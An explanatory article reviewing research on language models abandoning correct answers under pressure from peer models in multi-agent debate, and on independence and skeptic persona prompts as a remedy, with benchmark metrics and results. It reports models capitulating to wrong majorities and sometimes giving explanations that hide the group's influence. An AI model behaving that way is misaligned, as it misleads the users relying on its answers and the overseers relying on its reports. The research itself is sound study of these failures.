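# Independence and skeptic persona prompts as a remedy for capitulation in groups of language models

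## What happens when a language model gives in to a group of other models?

Independence and skeptic persona prompts are short instructions that tell a language model to check, or to doubt, the answers that other models give it. Developers add them to systems in which several models work on the same question. It is well documented that a model in such a system will often drop a correct answer once the other models agree on a wrong one. This is called capitulation, though researchers mostly study it as conformity, a term from social psychology. A persona prompt is an attractive remedy because it adds only a sentence or two of text and doesn't require retraining the model or redesigning the group.

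### One round of debate, step by step

A language model receives text, called the prompt, and writes a continuation. The prompt is its only contact with other models, so when several models "discuss" a question, a program copies each model's output into the others' prompts. The standard form of this is multi-agent debate, which Du, Li and colleagues (2023) run as follows in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*.

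1. Each agent (in the simplest case, each is a copy of the same model) receives the question and answers it alone.
2. The program pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response that takes them into account.
3. Each agent answers again. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for as many rounds as the developer wants.

In one worked example, two agents must count the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. In the first round, one agent correctly answers 175 + 140 + 280 = 595, while the other confuses its variables and answers 225. In the second round, the mistaken agent has its peer's solution in its prompt. It adopts the figure of 140 rubies but wrongly subtracts 35 from the emeralds and answers 560. In the third round, it says it agrees with the other agent and answers 595 without any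 new calculation. If the other agent had been wrong, the same kind of reply could have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) defines the procedure formally. Agent $i$ of $N$ draws a first answer $y_{i,1}$ to the question. In every later round $t$ it sees all the previous answers $y_{1,t-1}, \ldots, y_{N,t-1}$, including its own, and draws a revised answer $y_{i,t}$. After $T$ rounds the group's answer is the most common of $y_{1,T}, \ldots, y_{N,T}$. If the agents are copies of one model, their first answers differ only because the model samples its words at random. With $T = 1$ the procedure is a plain majority vote, so debate can improve or worsen the result of a vote only through the revisions.

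In the original experiments the revisions helped. Using three agents, two rounds and a ChatGPT model of the time, Du and colleagues raised arithmetic accuracy from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8% with debate, while a majority vote reached 69.0%. On grade-school word problems, a single agent scored 77%, the vote 81% and debate 85%. But pooling answers helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) point out in *LLMs Trust Their Own* that an agent copying the majority adds a vote but no new evidence.

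Developers usually divide a prompt into a system prompt, which sets the model's role, task and answer format, and a user prompt, which contains the question and, in a debate, the peers' answers. A persona prompt is an instruction, usually in the system prompt, that tells the model what kind of agent to be. An independence persona tells the agent to check its peers' answers against its own knowledge and decide for itself. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested one version in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. This version begins "You are a confident, independent expert" and forbids deferring to other assistants just because they agree. A skeptic persona is stronger and tells the agent to presume that its peers may be wrong or biased. A devil's advocate is an agent told to disagree with the group, whatever it would have answered itself.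 None of these instructions changes the model's parameters. The model receives the persona and the peers' answers as text in a single sequence, so whether it gives in depends on which has more influence on its answer.

### From Asch's lines to scripted peers

The template for measuring capitulation comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who about seventy years ago seated seven to nine male college students in a classroom and asked them to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one of them were his confederates, and on 12 of the 18 trials the confederates unanimously gave the same wrong answer. People who match such lines alone err less than 1% of the time. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports that the 123 real subjects went along with the wrong majority in 36.8% of their answers, though about a quarter of them never did. The error rate rose from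 3.6% with one opponent to 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, then stayed roughly flat up to fifteen. In interviews afterwards, some who had yielded said they had quickly concluded that the group was right, and others said they had not wanted to spoil the results.

Studies of models usually quote a lower figure, 32%, as the human rate. *Manufacturing Pessimism* adds that roughly 68% of the answers under pressure were independent. The human rate also varies between experiments. When Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with 210 people, they found 33% errors, and 25% when they paid for correct answers. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 strict replications with an average of 25%. The human evidence doesn't support a benchmark much more precise than a quarter to a third.

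*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts a language model in the place of the real subject in a conformity experiment. The researchers first ask the model factual questions alone and keep only those it answers correctly. They then ask each question again in a dialogue where every earlier participant has given the same wrong answer. For example, a model that correctly names Peterhouse as the oldest college in Cambridge switches to King's College after the other participants have all said King's College. These participants are scripted peers, meaning answers that the experimenter writes into the prompt, as opposed to live peers, which are models that answer and react. The dialogue format itself seems harmless. Adding more scripted peers barely lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, when their answers were random, but accuracy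 fell when they agreed on a wrong answer.

Soffer and colleagues rebuilt the line task in text, with each line as a row of equals signs, four characters to a unit of length. They also make the best case for scripted peers. A live peer's answer reaches the model as text too, so nothing in the prompt distinguishes it from an invented one, and scripting lets the experimenter control exactly how many peers there are and how wrong they are. But scripted peers can't react to the lone dissenter, whereas a live majority might change its answer if the dissenter had the better argument.

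### How often models give in

Hussain and Nielbo ran the broadest test with scripted peers, using 23 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) of 14 to 70 billion parameters and three question sets. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. SimpleQA asks for short facts and offers no options. Each model first answered every question alone. It then answered the ones it had got right again, with a few lines above each question in which one or four "other AI assistants" named a wrong answer. The conformity rate is the share of initially correct answers that change when peers disagree. Hussain and Nielbo count a change only if the model adopts the peers' answer, while some other studies count any move away from the correct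 one.

| Scripted peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Four wrong peers, plain statement | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers who profess certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

When models abandon a correct answer, they usually switch to the one their peers named. They did so in 83.6% of cases on MMLU, where each question has three wrong options, and in 89.4% on GPQA. Having one peer give the correct answer lowers the rates somewhat. Professed certainty also lowers them, in at least 21 of the 23 models on every test, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that a confident tone raised conformity in their four smaller models. The two studies used different models and different phrases, and neither shows which difference explains the conflict.

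Individual models varied widely around these averages. On MMLU, DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, the most easily swayed model in the pool, gave up 83.7% of its correct answers when faced with four wrong peers, while Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, the least easily swayed, gave up only 1.8%. On SimpleQA, however, the Yi model gave up 63.0%, so conformity rates depend on both the model and the test. The pool contains no closed commercial models.

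Some of the correct answers that models abandoned were also lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, so little was lost when they changed. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that lucky guesses made up roughly 12% of correct answers on MMLU and up to 57% on GPQA. They therefore looked only at answers that a model had already kept when one peer gave a wrong answer. Four peers still overturned 14.7% of those on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. Lucky guesses inflate the headline rates, especially on GPQA, but the effect remains after this correction.

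Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested how much of this capitulation is social. They took six smaller open models, of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and repeated the line "The answer is B", giving a wrong answer, six times without naming a speaker. This flipped 66.5% of the correct answers, against 10.3% for a simple request to double-check. Attributing each line to a numbered person gave 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors gave 79.4%. The text did have to name a real option, since asserting a nonexistent option E changed only 15.2%. Hussain and Nielbo ran no speaker-free control, so we don't know how much of the capitulation they measured was social, and their larger models may behave differently. The finding matters for the remedy because an instruction to distrust one's peers is aimed at speakers, while in small models at least, most of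 the effect comes from the repeated answer.

### What predicts giving in

A model's initial confidence is one good predictor of whether it will give in. On MMLU, Zhu and colleagues measured this confidence as the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer before any peers appeared. Confidence was higher on questions where the model never gave in, however many confederates they added, than on questions where it gave in at least once (p-values below 0.001). An open-ended test of factual recall showed a similar pattern.

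Models also tend to conform less in subjects where they are more accurate. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its conformity. Hussain and Nielbo found −0.92 when they averaged each subject over their 23 models. The correlation is weaker between whole models (−0.64 on MMLU, −0.49 on GPQA), and the number of active parameters is almost uncorrelated with their conformity (+0.01 on MMLU). On SimpleQA, the correlation between accuracy and conformity is also weak (−0.17). Hussain and Nielbo suggest that this is because knowing many facts gives a model no way to check any particular one. Within SimpleQA, the models gave in most on answers that are numbers (77.5%) or dates (74.4%) and less on names of people (59.8%), which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

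Soffer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different design, in which 12 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters worked on nine tasks alongside seven scripted peers who gave only an answer letter. Average conformity was 13.3%. The six models that solved at least 70% of the items when alone conformed at 10.4%, well below the 32% rate for Asch's subjects and the 25% rate in replications. The comparison with people is loose, since a model doesn't risk embarrassment in front of a classroom. On the text version of the line task, five of the twelve models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, exceeded the human rate. General ability did not significantly predict a model's average conformity in this smaller pool (rank correlation of −0.45, p = 0.14). Task difficulty did predict conformity, as each model tended to give in most on the tasks that the other eleven found hardest.

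So the models that most need their peers' help are also the easiest to mislead, on the questions where they need it most. An unsure model has good reason to take other opinions seriously, but it does so even when they are wrong.

### When the peers are live

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used real opponents instead of scripted ones, mostly in teams of three commercial models such as gpt-5-mini and gemini-2.5-flash. The agents had to work out whether each character in a logic puzzle was a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. Each agent first assigned all the roles alone. The team then argued about one character at a time, and every agent could revise its answer after each argument.

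Agents that started a round in a correct majority finished it correct more than 97% of the time, but agents that started in a wrong majority rarely corrected themselves. In one team, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a weak model on these puzzles, did so in 3.6% of cases, while the stronger gpt-5-mini and gemini-2.5-flash did so in 30.0% and 34.4%. This behavior is related to capitulation but differs from it, because these agents held the wrong answer from the start. Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to majority pressure. Inability could explain part of the gap, since a model that cannot solve the puzzle will stay wrong with or without a majority.

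Debate still helped. The share of puzzles that the teams solved rose from 17.3% before debate to 69.3% after it for four-character puzzles, and from 3.3% to 36.0% for eight-character puzzles. The moves that contributed most to a correct final answer were the rare ones in which an agent left a wrong majority for the right answer, and they mattered more as the puzzles got harder. A group loses these moves if its agents always go along with the majority.

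### Independence by instruction

A model that capitulates had the right answer one prompt earlier, which suggests that its problem is sticking to the answer more than knowing it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal states of agents that had given in and found that, on average, these still represented the intermediate fact behind their first answer. They also represented the fact behind the peers' answer, but the experiments did not test whether any single agent holds both at once.

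Evidence also suggests that a line of text can change how much weight a model gives its peers. Soffer and colleagues told models in the system prompt that they belonged to "Group Blue" and labelled each peer Blue or Green. Seven wrong peers with the model's own colour raised conformity from 13.3% to 16.4%, while seven with the other colour cut it to 4.2%. The colours carry no information about who is right, so the models were discounting outsiders whether or not they were correct, rather than judging answers better.

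The idea of prompting models to resist their peers goes back to the start of the field. Du and colleagues remarked that their agents were rather "agreeable", perhaps because of training on human feedback, and that prompts which made them more "stubborn" led to longer debates and better final answers. With independence and skeptic personas, the developer tells the agent to judge for itself or to expect its peers to be wrong, hoping to make it more independent. The risk is that the agent will also stop listening to peers who are right.

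## How can a bad capitulation be told from a sensible change of mind?

If a test only exposes a model to wrong peers, every change of answer counts as an error, so a model that ignores its peers gets a perfect score. A test of whether an independence or skeptic persona helps also has to include correct peers and count the corrections the persona prevents.

With an answer key, it is easy to tell a bad capitulation from a sensible change of mind. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), for example, labels an agent's move to the majority's answer informational if that answer scores higher than the agent's previous one, and harmful if it scores lower. But an agent in use has no answer key. According to *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), a filter applied after agents revise their answers must in effect know which answer is correct to block harmful revisions and let beneficial ones through. A system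 that knew this would have little need for its peers. Researchers can therefore use an answer key to measure how often a model changes its mind for the worse over many questions, but this doesn't identify a bad capitulation as it happens.

### Conformity rate and independence rate

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, introduced BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. They ran it on 11 models, including GPT-4o. Each model first answers alone, then answers again after six scripted peers, under four protocols:

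- **Wrong Guidance:** the peers agree on a wrong answer.
- **Correct Guidance:** the peers agree on the right answer.
- **Trust:** the peers are right in several earlier rounds, then agree on a wrong answer.
- **Doubt:** the peers are wrong in several earlier rounds, then agree on the right answer.

Let $Q^{0}_{\checkmark}$ and $Q^{0}_{\times}$ be the questions that the model gets right and wrong alone, and let $Q^{P}_{\checkmark}$ and $Q^{P}_{\times}$ be the same under protocol $P$. BenchForm's conformity rate counts any move from a right answer to a wrong one:

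$$\mathrm{CR}^{P} = \frac{|Q^{0}_{\checkmark} \cap Q^{P}_{\times}|}{|Q^{0}_{\checkmark}|}$$

For the largest model in each of five families, the conformity rate averaged 23.5% under Wrong Guidance, 31.3% under Trust and 47.2% under Doubt. "Conformity" is an odd name for the Doubt figure, because the peers in that protocol end up giving the same correct answer that the model gave alone. A model that now gets the question wrong has therefore moved away from the group. Llama3.1-8B did this on 91.2% of the questions it had answered correctly alone.

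The independence rate is the share of initially correct answers that survive both Trust and Doubt:

$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{|Q^{0}_{\checkmark} \cap Q^{T}_{\checkmark} \cap Q^{D}_{\checkmark}|}{|Q^{0}_{\checkmark}|}$$

Within the Qwen2 family, the score rose from 19.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 57.6% for the 72-billion-parameter model. But it counts only questions the model answered correctly alone, so a model that repeated its first answer whatever its peers said would score 100%.

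### Resistance and receptivity

Two other rates fill this gap. Resistance, $R$, is the share of initially correct answers that a model keeps when its peers are wrong. Receptivity, $U$, is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are right. With $W$ for wrong peers and $C$ for correct ones:

$$R = \frac{|Q^{0}_{\checkmark} \cap Q^{W}_{\checkmark}|}{|Q^{0}_{\checkmark}|} \qquad U = \frac{|Q^{0}_{\times} \cap Q^{C}_{\checkmark}|}{|Q^{0}_{\times}|}$$

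The letter $U$ comes from "utility", the term for receptivity in the KAIROS benchmark from *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025). The opposite of receptivity is stubborn wrongness, where a model keeps a wrong answer even though its peers offer the right one.

Weng and colleagues also measured receptivity, as the conformity rate under Correct Guidance. They acknowledge that this kind of conformity can be useful, but they mark lower values as better in their results, and the persona prompts they tested lowered this rate along with the other conformity rates.

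Resistance equals one minus the conformity rate only if every switch to a wrong answer counts as conformity, as in BenchForm. Hussain and Nielbo count only switches to the peers' answer, which leaves out the 2–9% of initially correct answers that the model replaced with a third answer or an abstention.

It takes both rates to see whether a model is selective. Suppose an agent adopts whatever its peers say with a fixed probability $d$, whether they are right or wrong. Its resistance is then $1-d$ and its receptivity is $d$, so the two always add up to 1. A sum above 1 means that the agent accepts right answers more readily than wrong ones. BenchForm's figures allow this calculation, with resistance as 100% minus the conformity rate under Wrong Guidance:

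| Model | Resistance | Receptivity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 4.7% | 98.7% | 103.4% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 90.8% | 12.0% | 102.8% |
| Llama3-70B | 85.3% | 35.9% | 121.2% |
| Qwen2-72B | 71.1% | 56.1% | 127.2% |

Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-70B have almost the same sum, although they are the worst and best of these models on conformity, because Qwen2-7B accepts nearly everything and Llama3.1-70B nearly nothing. Qwen2-72B gives in to wrong peers about three times as often as Llama3.1-70B, but it is far more selective. Its selectivity doesn't show that it evaluates what its peers tell it. A model can get a sum above 1 just by being less willing to change the answers it is surer of, provided those are more often right.

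### Independence and anticonformity

Hussain and Nielbo link these rates to a distinction that the psychologist Richard Willis drew in 1965. They describe independence as judging each peer's claim on its merits, and anticonformity as refusing to move. Willis defined the terms differently. *An Experimental Study of Three Response Modes in Social Influence Situations* (Willis and Hollander, 1963) defines an independent person as one who knows what the group expects, and may well evaluate it, but gives it zero weight in the decision, and an anticonformist as one who does the opposite of what the group expects. *Proposal of a Double Diamond Model of Social Response* (Nail, Di Domenico and MacDonald, 2013) points out that this makes anticonformity a form of dependence, like conformity, because the group's position determines the response in both cases.

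By Willis's definitions, an agent that refuses to change its answer is independent. An agent that accepts good answers from its peers and rejects bad ones would count as a mixture of conformist and independent. Developers want this second kind of agent, but Willis's scheme has no separate name for it.

The 1963 experiment shows how to tell the types apart. Thirty-six students judged whether each of 100 lines was longer or shorter than a stated length, though every line was exactly that length. Each student then saw judgments that supposedly came from a partner and could answer again. The experimenters made the partner agree with the student's first judgment half the time. If the partner disagrees, an independent student and an anticonformist will both keep their first answer. If the partner agrees, the independent student still keeps it, but the anticonformist changes it.

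Willis and Hollander therefore scored net conformity as $c - a$, where $c$ is the share of disagreements in which the student switched to the partner's answer and $a$ is the share of agreements in which the student abandoned the shared answer. Students who learned that their partner was nearly always right averaged 0.54, and students who learned that they were nearly always right averaged 0.08. Those whose partner was nearly always wrong averaged −0.14. These groups also got different instructions and rewards, so the feedback alone may not explain the differences. On a question with two options, contradicting a reliably wrong partner can be a good strategy because the other option is usually right. The students who found such a partner extremely helpful also tended to be the most contrary.

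The same logic applies to language models, with the desired agent added:

| Agent | Right at first, peers wrong | Wrong at first, peers right | Right at first, peers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformist | Gives in | Corrects itself | Keeps the answer |
| Independent in Willis's sense (stubborn) | Keeps the answer | Stays wrong | Keeps the answer |
| Anticonformist | Keeps the answer | Stays wrong | Drops the answer |
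| Judges claims on their merits | Keeps the answer | Corrects itself | Keeps the answer |

If the peers are always wrong, a stubborn agent, an anticonformist and an agent that judges claims on their merits all get the same score. Only the agent that judges on the merits will switch to the right answer when it is wrong and its peers are correct. The stubborn agent and the anticonformist can be told apart when peers agree with a correct first answer, as in BenchForm's Doubt protocol, because only the anticonformist will then change its answer.

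Psychologists also ask whether people who give in have changed their minds. Nail and colleagues call it conversion if they have and compliance if they only go along in public. In one of Asch's experiments, the error rate fell from 36.7% to 12.5% when subjects could answer privately, which suggests that most of them were complying. The distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because it keeps no private opinion between prompts. Once the peers' answers are removed from its prompt, they no longer affect its response.

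### From the two rates to accuracy

Suppose an agent answers a share $p$ of the questions correctly alone. After hearing its peers, it keeps a share $R$ of those answers and corrects a share $U$ of the remaining $1-p$. Its new accuracy, as Song and colleagues write it in slightly different notation, is

$$A' = pR + (1-p)U$$

An agent with $p = 0.70$, $R = 0.80$ and $U = 0.50$ has an accuracy of $0.56 + 0.15 = 71\%$ after the interaction. If a persona prompt raises $R$ to 0.88 and lowers $U$ to 0.30, the conformity rate falls from 20% to 12%, but accuracy also falls slightly, to $0.616 + 0.09 = 70.6\%$.

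More generally, a persona that raises resistance by $\Delta R$ and costs $\Delta U$ of receptivity improves accuracy only if $p\,\Delta R > (1-p)\,\Delta U$. In the example the gain is 5.6 points and the loss is 6. The result depends heavily on how often the agent is right to begin with, as the same two sets of rates show at other values of $p$:

| Accuracy alone | After peers, no persona | After peers, with persona |
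|---|---|---|
| 40% | 62.0% | 53.2% |
| 70% | 71.0% | 70.6% |
| 90% | 77.0% | 82.2% |

So the same prompt can help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones. Models give in more on subjects they know less well, so real prompts won't change the two rates by the same amount at every difficulty, but the weighting by $p$ still applies.

The formula holds only if $R$ and $U$ are measured with the same mix of peers as the accuracy they are meant to predict. If $R$ comes from a test with unanimously wrong peers and $U$ from a test with unanimously right ones, the formula describes a group that, unlike real groups, always contradicts the agent and is right exactly when the agent is wrong.

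KAIROS simulates a quiz contest in which scripted peers either repeat the model's own first answer or oppose it in one of two ways. Some opponents give the most plausible wrong alternative. Others pose an easier challenge, giving the correct answer if the model was wrong and an implausible one if it was right. How often a model keeps its correct answers and fixes its wrong ones depends strongly on the peers' behavior. When peers that had always agreed with Qwen2.5-14B repeated its answer, it kept 99.2% of its correct answers and fixed only 2.9% of its wrong ones. When peers with the same record posed the easier challenge, it kept 51.2% and fixed 72.5%.

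Song and colleagues conclude that models with 3 to 14 billion parameters lose more correct answers through peer influence than they gain. Part of this loss comes from the benchmark's design, since two of its three kinds of peer contradict a model that is right, while only one offers the correct answer to a model that is wrong.

### Answers that change without any peers

All of these measures count a change of answer as the peers' influence, but language models also change their answers when someone just asks again. Besides conformity, independence and anticonformity, Willis's 1965 model included a fourth response, in which a person changes the answer at every opportunity whatever the others think. Nail and colleagues quote critics who found it hard to imagine why anyone would do this, but some language models come fairly close to it.

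In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the answer changing remains when agents don't see their peers' answers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The analysis used the 1,040 questions that split the copies and had complete second-round data, which gave 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. Starting from the same first answer, each agent answered again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the other agents' answers, or seeing those answers with the reasoning behind them. The peers' answers were real outputs of the other copies, but the agents had only one round of revision and could not reply to each other.

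| Condition | Agents that changed their answer | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority-vote accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.88% | 76.22% |
| Reconsidering alone | 36.98% | 42.17% | 77.35% |
| Peers' answers | 46.85% | 44.48% | 77.18% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.56% | 45.87% | 77.35% |

More than a third of the agents changed their answer when they reconsidered it alone. Of the 2,436 changes that followed peers' answers, 55.1% came from agents that also changed when alone, though not always to the same answer. Reconsidering alone raised the accuracy of the majority vote as much as full debate did, while debate with reasoning used 57% more tokens (the units of text that determine the cost). The comparison covered only one round of debate among identical models, so it doesn't show that longer or more diverse debates are useless.

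Hao and colleagues therefore define a stricter conformity rate. Among the 3,277 pairs in which the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone, they measure the share in which it adopted a peer's answer. This happened in 960 pairs, or 29.3%. Of these changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another, so it would be wrong to call most of them capitulations.

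Models differ widely in how often they change their answers when reconsidering alone. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer, 47.8%, when it could see its peers' answers. A control without peers is therefore necessary, but its result depends partly on the wording of the prompt. In a separate check on GPQA, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. A persona prompt also changes the wording, so a fair test would add the persona to the control too.

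Hao and colleagues also found that many mistaken agents had little chance of being corrected. Among the 1,811 agents that were wrong at first and kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11.3% faced a majority that had it. The researchers then scripted the four peers' answers for 250 such cases. Accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. So receptivity in a real group depends on how many peers have the right answer as well as on how readily the agent accepts correction.

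Studies disagree on whether models are more easily misled than corrected. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) compares unanimous peers with peers who disagree among themselves. Unanimously wrong peers raised the share of correct answers that models abandoned from 15.6% to 62.9%, while unanimously right peers raised the share of wrong answers that models corrected only from 32.7% to 51.5%. Hao and colleagues found the reverse after adjusting for how many peers shared the agent's first answer. Agents that saw peers' answers adopted a wrong one in 24.4% of the cases where they had been right, and the correct one in 33.1% of the cases where they had been wrong and at least one peer was right.

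The designs differ, and both comparisons are between questions the model could answer and questions it couldn't. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* acknowledges that the questions it couldn't answer are harder, so a low correction rate may reflect difficulty as well as resistance to correction.

### Lucky guesses

The metrics count some sensible changes of answer as capitulations. A model that guessed at random should switch when four peers all name another option, unless it has reason to distrust them. If its guess was correct, the metrics still count the switch as a capitulation.

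Hussain and Nielbo split the initially correct answers by whether the model had kept them against a single wrong peer. On MMLU, four wrong peers overturned 14.7% of the answers it had kept and 73.4% of the rest. On GPQA, the figures were 34.4% and 84.0%. The answers the model had kept are the ones it most plausibly knew, so abandoning them is the clearest case of bad capitulation.

The check itself produces part of this contrast, since a model that gave up an answer to one peer will often give it up to four. The answers that failed the check probably include both lucky guesses and facts that the model knew but was unsure of. The 73.4% is therefore not an estimate of how often models abandon guesses, and the 14.7% may leave out some cases where a model abandoned something it knew. Receptivity has a similar problem, because a model gets the same credit for copying the right answer as for understanding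 why it is right.

### An independence prompt with and without the answer key

Hao and colleagues showed how much these distinctions matter in practice in two tests of a prompt meant to promote independence in GPT-4o. In one, they used the answer key to select 1,466 cases in which the agent was right at first and kept its answer when reconsidering alone. They ranked these cases by the predicted risk that peers would mislead the agent. In the riskiest fifth, the prompt cut harmful changes by 13.6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 14.6 points. It brought no significant benefit in a random fifth or in the least risky fifth. Every agent in this test started with the right answer, so the prompt could not have prevented any corrections.

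The other test was closer to real use because it did not rely on the answer key. The researchers ranked all 5,200 cases by how likely the agent was to adopt a peer's answer and used the prompt on the top fifth. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 points, beneficial ones by 2.1, and switches between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points (95% confidence interval −3.5 to +2.0), so the prompt had no detectable benefit.

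The ranking scored 0.80 at identifying agents that would change their answer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar model scored only 0.66 at predicting which agents would change from right to wrong.

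## Do prompts to think independently reduce capitulation?

Prompts to think independently reduce capitulation in large models misled by scripted peers. On BenchForm, Weng and colleagues' benchmark, five such models lost 16% to 43% fewer correct answers when given an independence persona. In a later test on smaller models with the KAIROS benchmark, a similar persona barely raised accuracy when peers were present, and it widened the gap between the models' performance alone and with peers. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in model size and in what each benchmark measures.

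### What a model sees in BenchForm

Weng and colleagues built BenchForm's 3,299 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, taking up to 300 questions from each of 13 tasks. Some tasks have a provable answer, such as working out the order of five objects from clues, or whether the last person in a chain of truth-tellers and liars is telling the truth. Other tasks, such as recommending a film to someone who liked certain others or picking the one-character change that turns a band's name into a joke, have right answers that are partly a matter of taste.

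The prompt tells the model that it is taking part in a question-and-answer session with six other players. After the question comes one line from each player, with names such as Mary, John and George. Each line states a choice in one of 21 stock phrasings ("I'd opt for...", "I'd stand by...") without giving a reason. The model answers last and may write only the option it chooses. Under the Trust and Doubt protocols, the prompt first shows five earlier questions with the players' answers. It doesn't mark those answers as right or wrong, so the model can learn how reliable its peers are only by solving the earlier questions itself. Longer histories have more effect. Increasing the history from one earlier question to five raised Llama3-70B's conformity rate from 33.9% to 44.4% under Trust and from 62.3% to 69.9% under Doubt.

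The model's solo answer in BenchForm comes from a separate run and doesn't appear in the prompt, so a persona can't make the model stick to it. To "keep" a correct answer, the model has to reach it again while six other players answer differently. Some answers would also have changed between runs without any peers. Weng and colleagues ran each experiment three times, which makes the averages more stable but doesn't remove those changes from the conformity rate.

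The models' accuracy when answering alone also varies a lot between tasks. GPT-4o scored 99.7% alone on a task about when a person was free during the day, and still scored 91.7% under Trust. On the liar puzzles, which are true-or-false questions, it scored 55.0% alone, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and 6.4% under Trust. Many of the correct answers that a persona could preserve on the liar puzzles were lucky guesses.

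### Three wordings

Before writing any personas, Weng and colleagues questioned Llama3-70B and Qwen2-72B in 514 cases where the model had gone along with the group. They asked why it had chosen its answer, what it thought of the others' answers, and what it would choose if asked again. Llama3-70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2-72B in only 7 of 260. A model's explanation of its answer is weak evidence of what caused the answer, but the Qwen2-72B result is a reason to doubt that a model will recognise pressure just because its prompt mentions it.

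Up to this point, every model had run with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Weng and colleagues wrote three replacements:

- The mild version describes "an independent and helpful assistant" that always thinks twice, double-checks and listens to both sides.
- The skeptical version describes "a critical and independent thinker". It tells the model that other players' answers may contain errors or biases, and that it should check them against its own knowledge, "resist the pressure to conform" and answer only after verifying the information.
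- The third version describes "a thoughtful and independent thinker". It keeps the instructions to check and verify, drops the mention of bias and pressure, and adds that the model should be open to agreeing with others when they are correct.

The mild version doesn't mention the peers' answers. In a unanimous group, "both sides" can only mean the six peers' answer and the answer the model would otherwise have given, so the instruction gives the model little guidance.

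The skeptical version is a full skeptic persona because it tells the model something about its peers before the model has read their responses. It also tells the model which way to lean. It gives no instruction for when the check shows that the peers are right, though a model that followed it exactly would presumably agree with them.

The third version makes the agent's answer depend on what its check finds. It's the closest of the three to what developers want, an agent that judges claims on their merits, but it requires a model that can do the checking. A model that doesn't know the answer has nothing to check against. In BenchForm, even a capable model can't write out a check, since the prompt allows it only to name an option. The persona may therefore work mostly by changing how much weight the model gives its peers' answers, and less by making it verify anything.

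Hao and colleagues used a narrower wording in their tests on GPT-4o. They told the agent not to change an answer merely because other agents had chosen differently, without casting doubt on those agents.

Weng and colleagues tested all three versions on Llama3-70B and Qwen2-72B and chose the third. They chose it using the same questions on which they report its results, so the figures for those two models may slightly overstate how well it works. GPT-4o, Llama3.1-405B and GLM-4-Plus (from the Chinese company Zhipu) are a fairer test because they were not used to choose the prompt.

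### Results under misleading peers

The independence rate, which counts the correct answers that a model keeps under both the Trust and Doubt protocols, rose in all five models. The last column of the table shows how much the persona reduced the share of correct answers that the model lost under at least one protocol.

| Model | Independence rate, default prompt | Independence rate, persona | Reduction in lost answers |
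|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 28.6% | 40.0% | 16% |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.6% | 68.6% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 74.6% | 43% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 56.1% | 64.5% | 19% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 51.0% | 70.9% | 41% |

With the persona, GPT-4o's conformity rate fell from 37.9% to 23.8% under the Trust protocol and from 26.6% to 15.8% under the Doubt protocol. GLM-4-Plus's rate fell by more, from 32.8% to 16.8% under Trust and from 40.4% to 22.6% under Doubt. Llama3.1-405B's rate fell from 43.2% to 34.9% under Doubt. Llama3-70B and Qwen2-72B also conformed less with the persona under every protocol.

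These effects are large for a few sentences of text, but GPT-4o still lost a quarter of its correct answers and Llama3-70B lost 60%. Having only three of the six peers agree on the misleading answer helped GPT-4o more than the persona did. Its independence rate in that condition, without the persona, was 81.5%.

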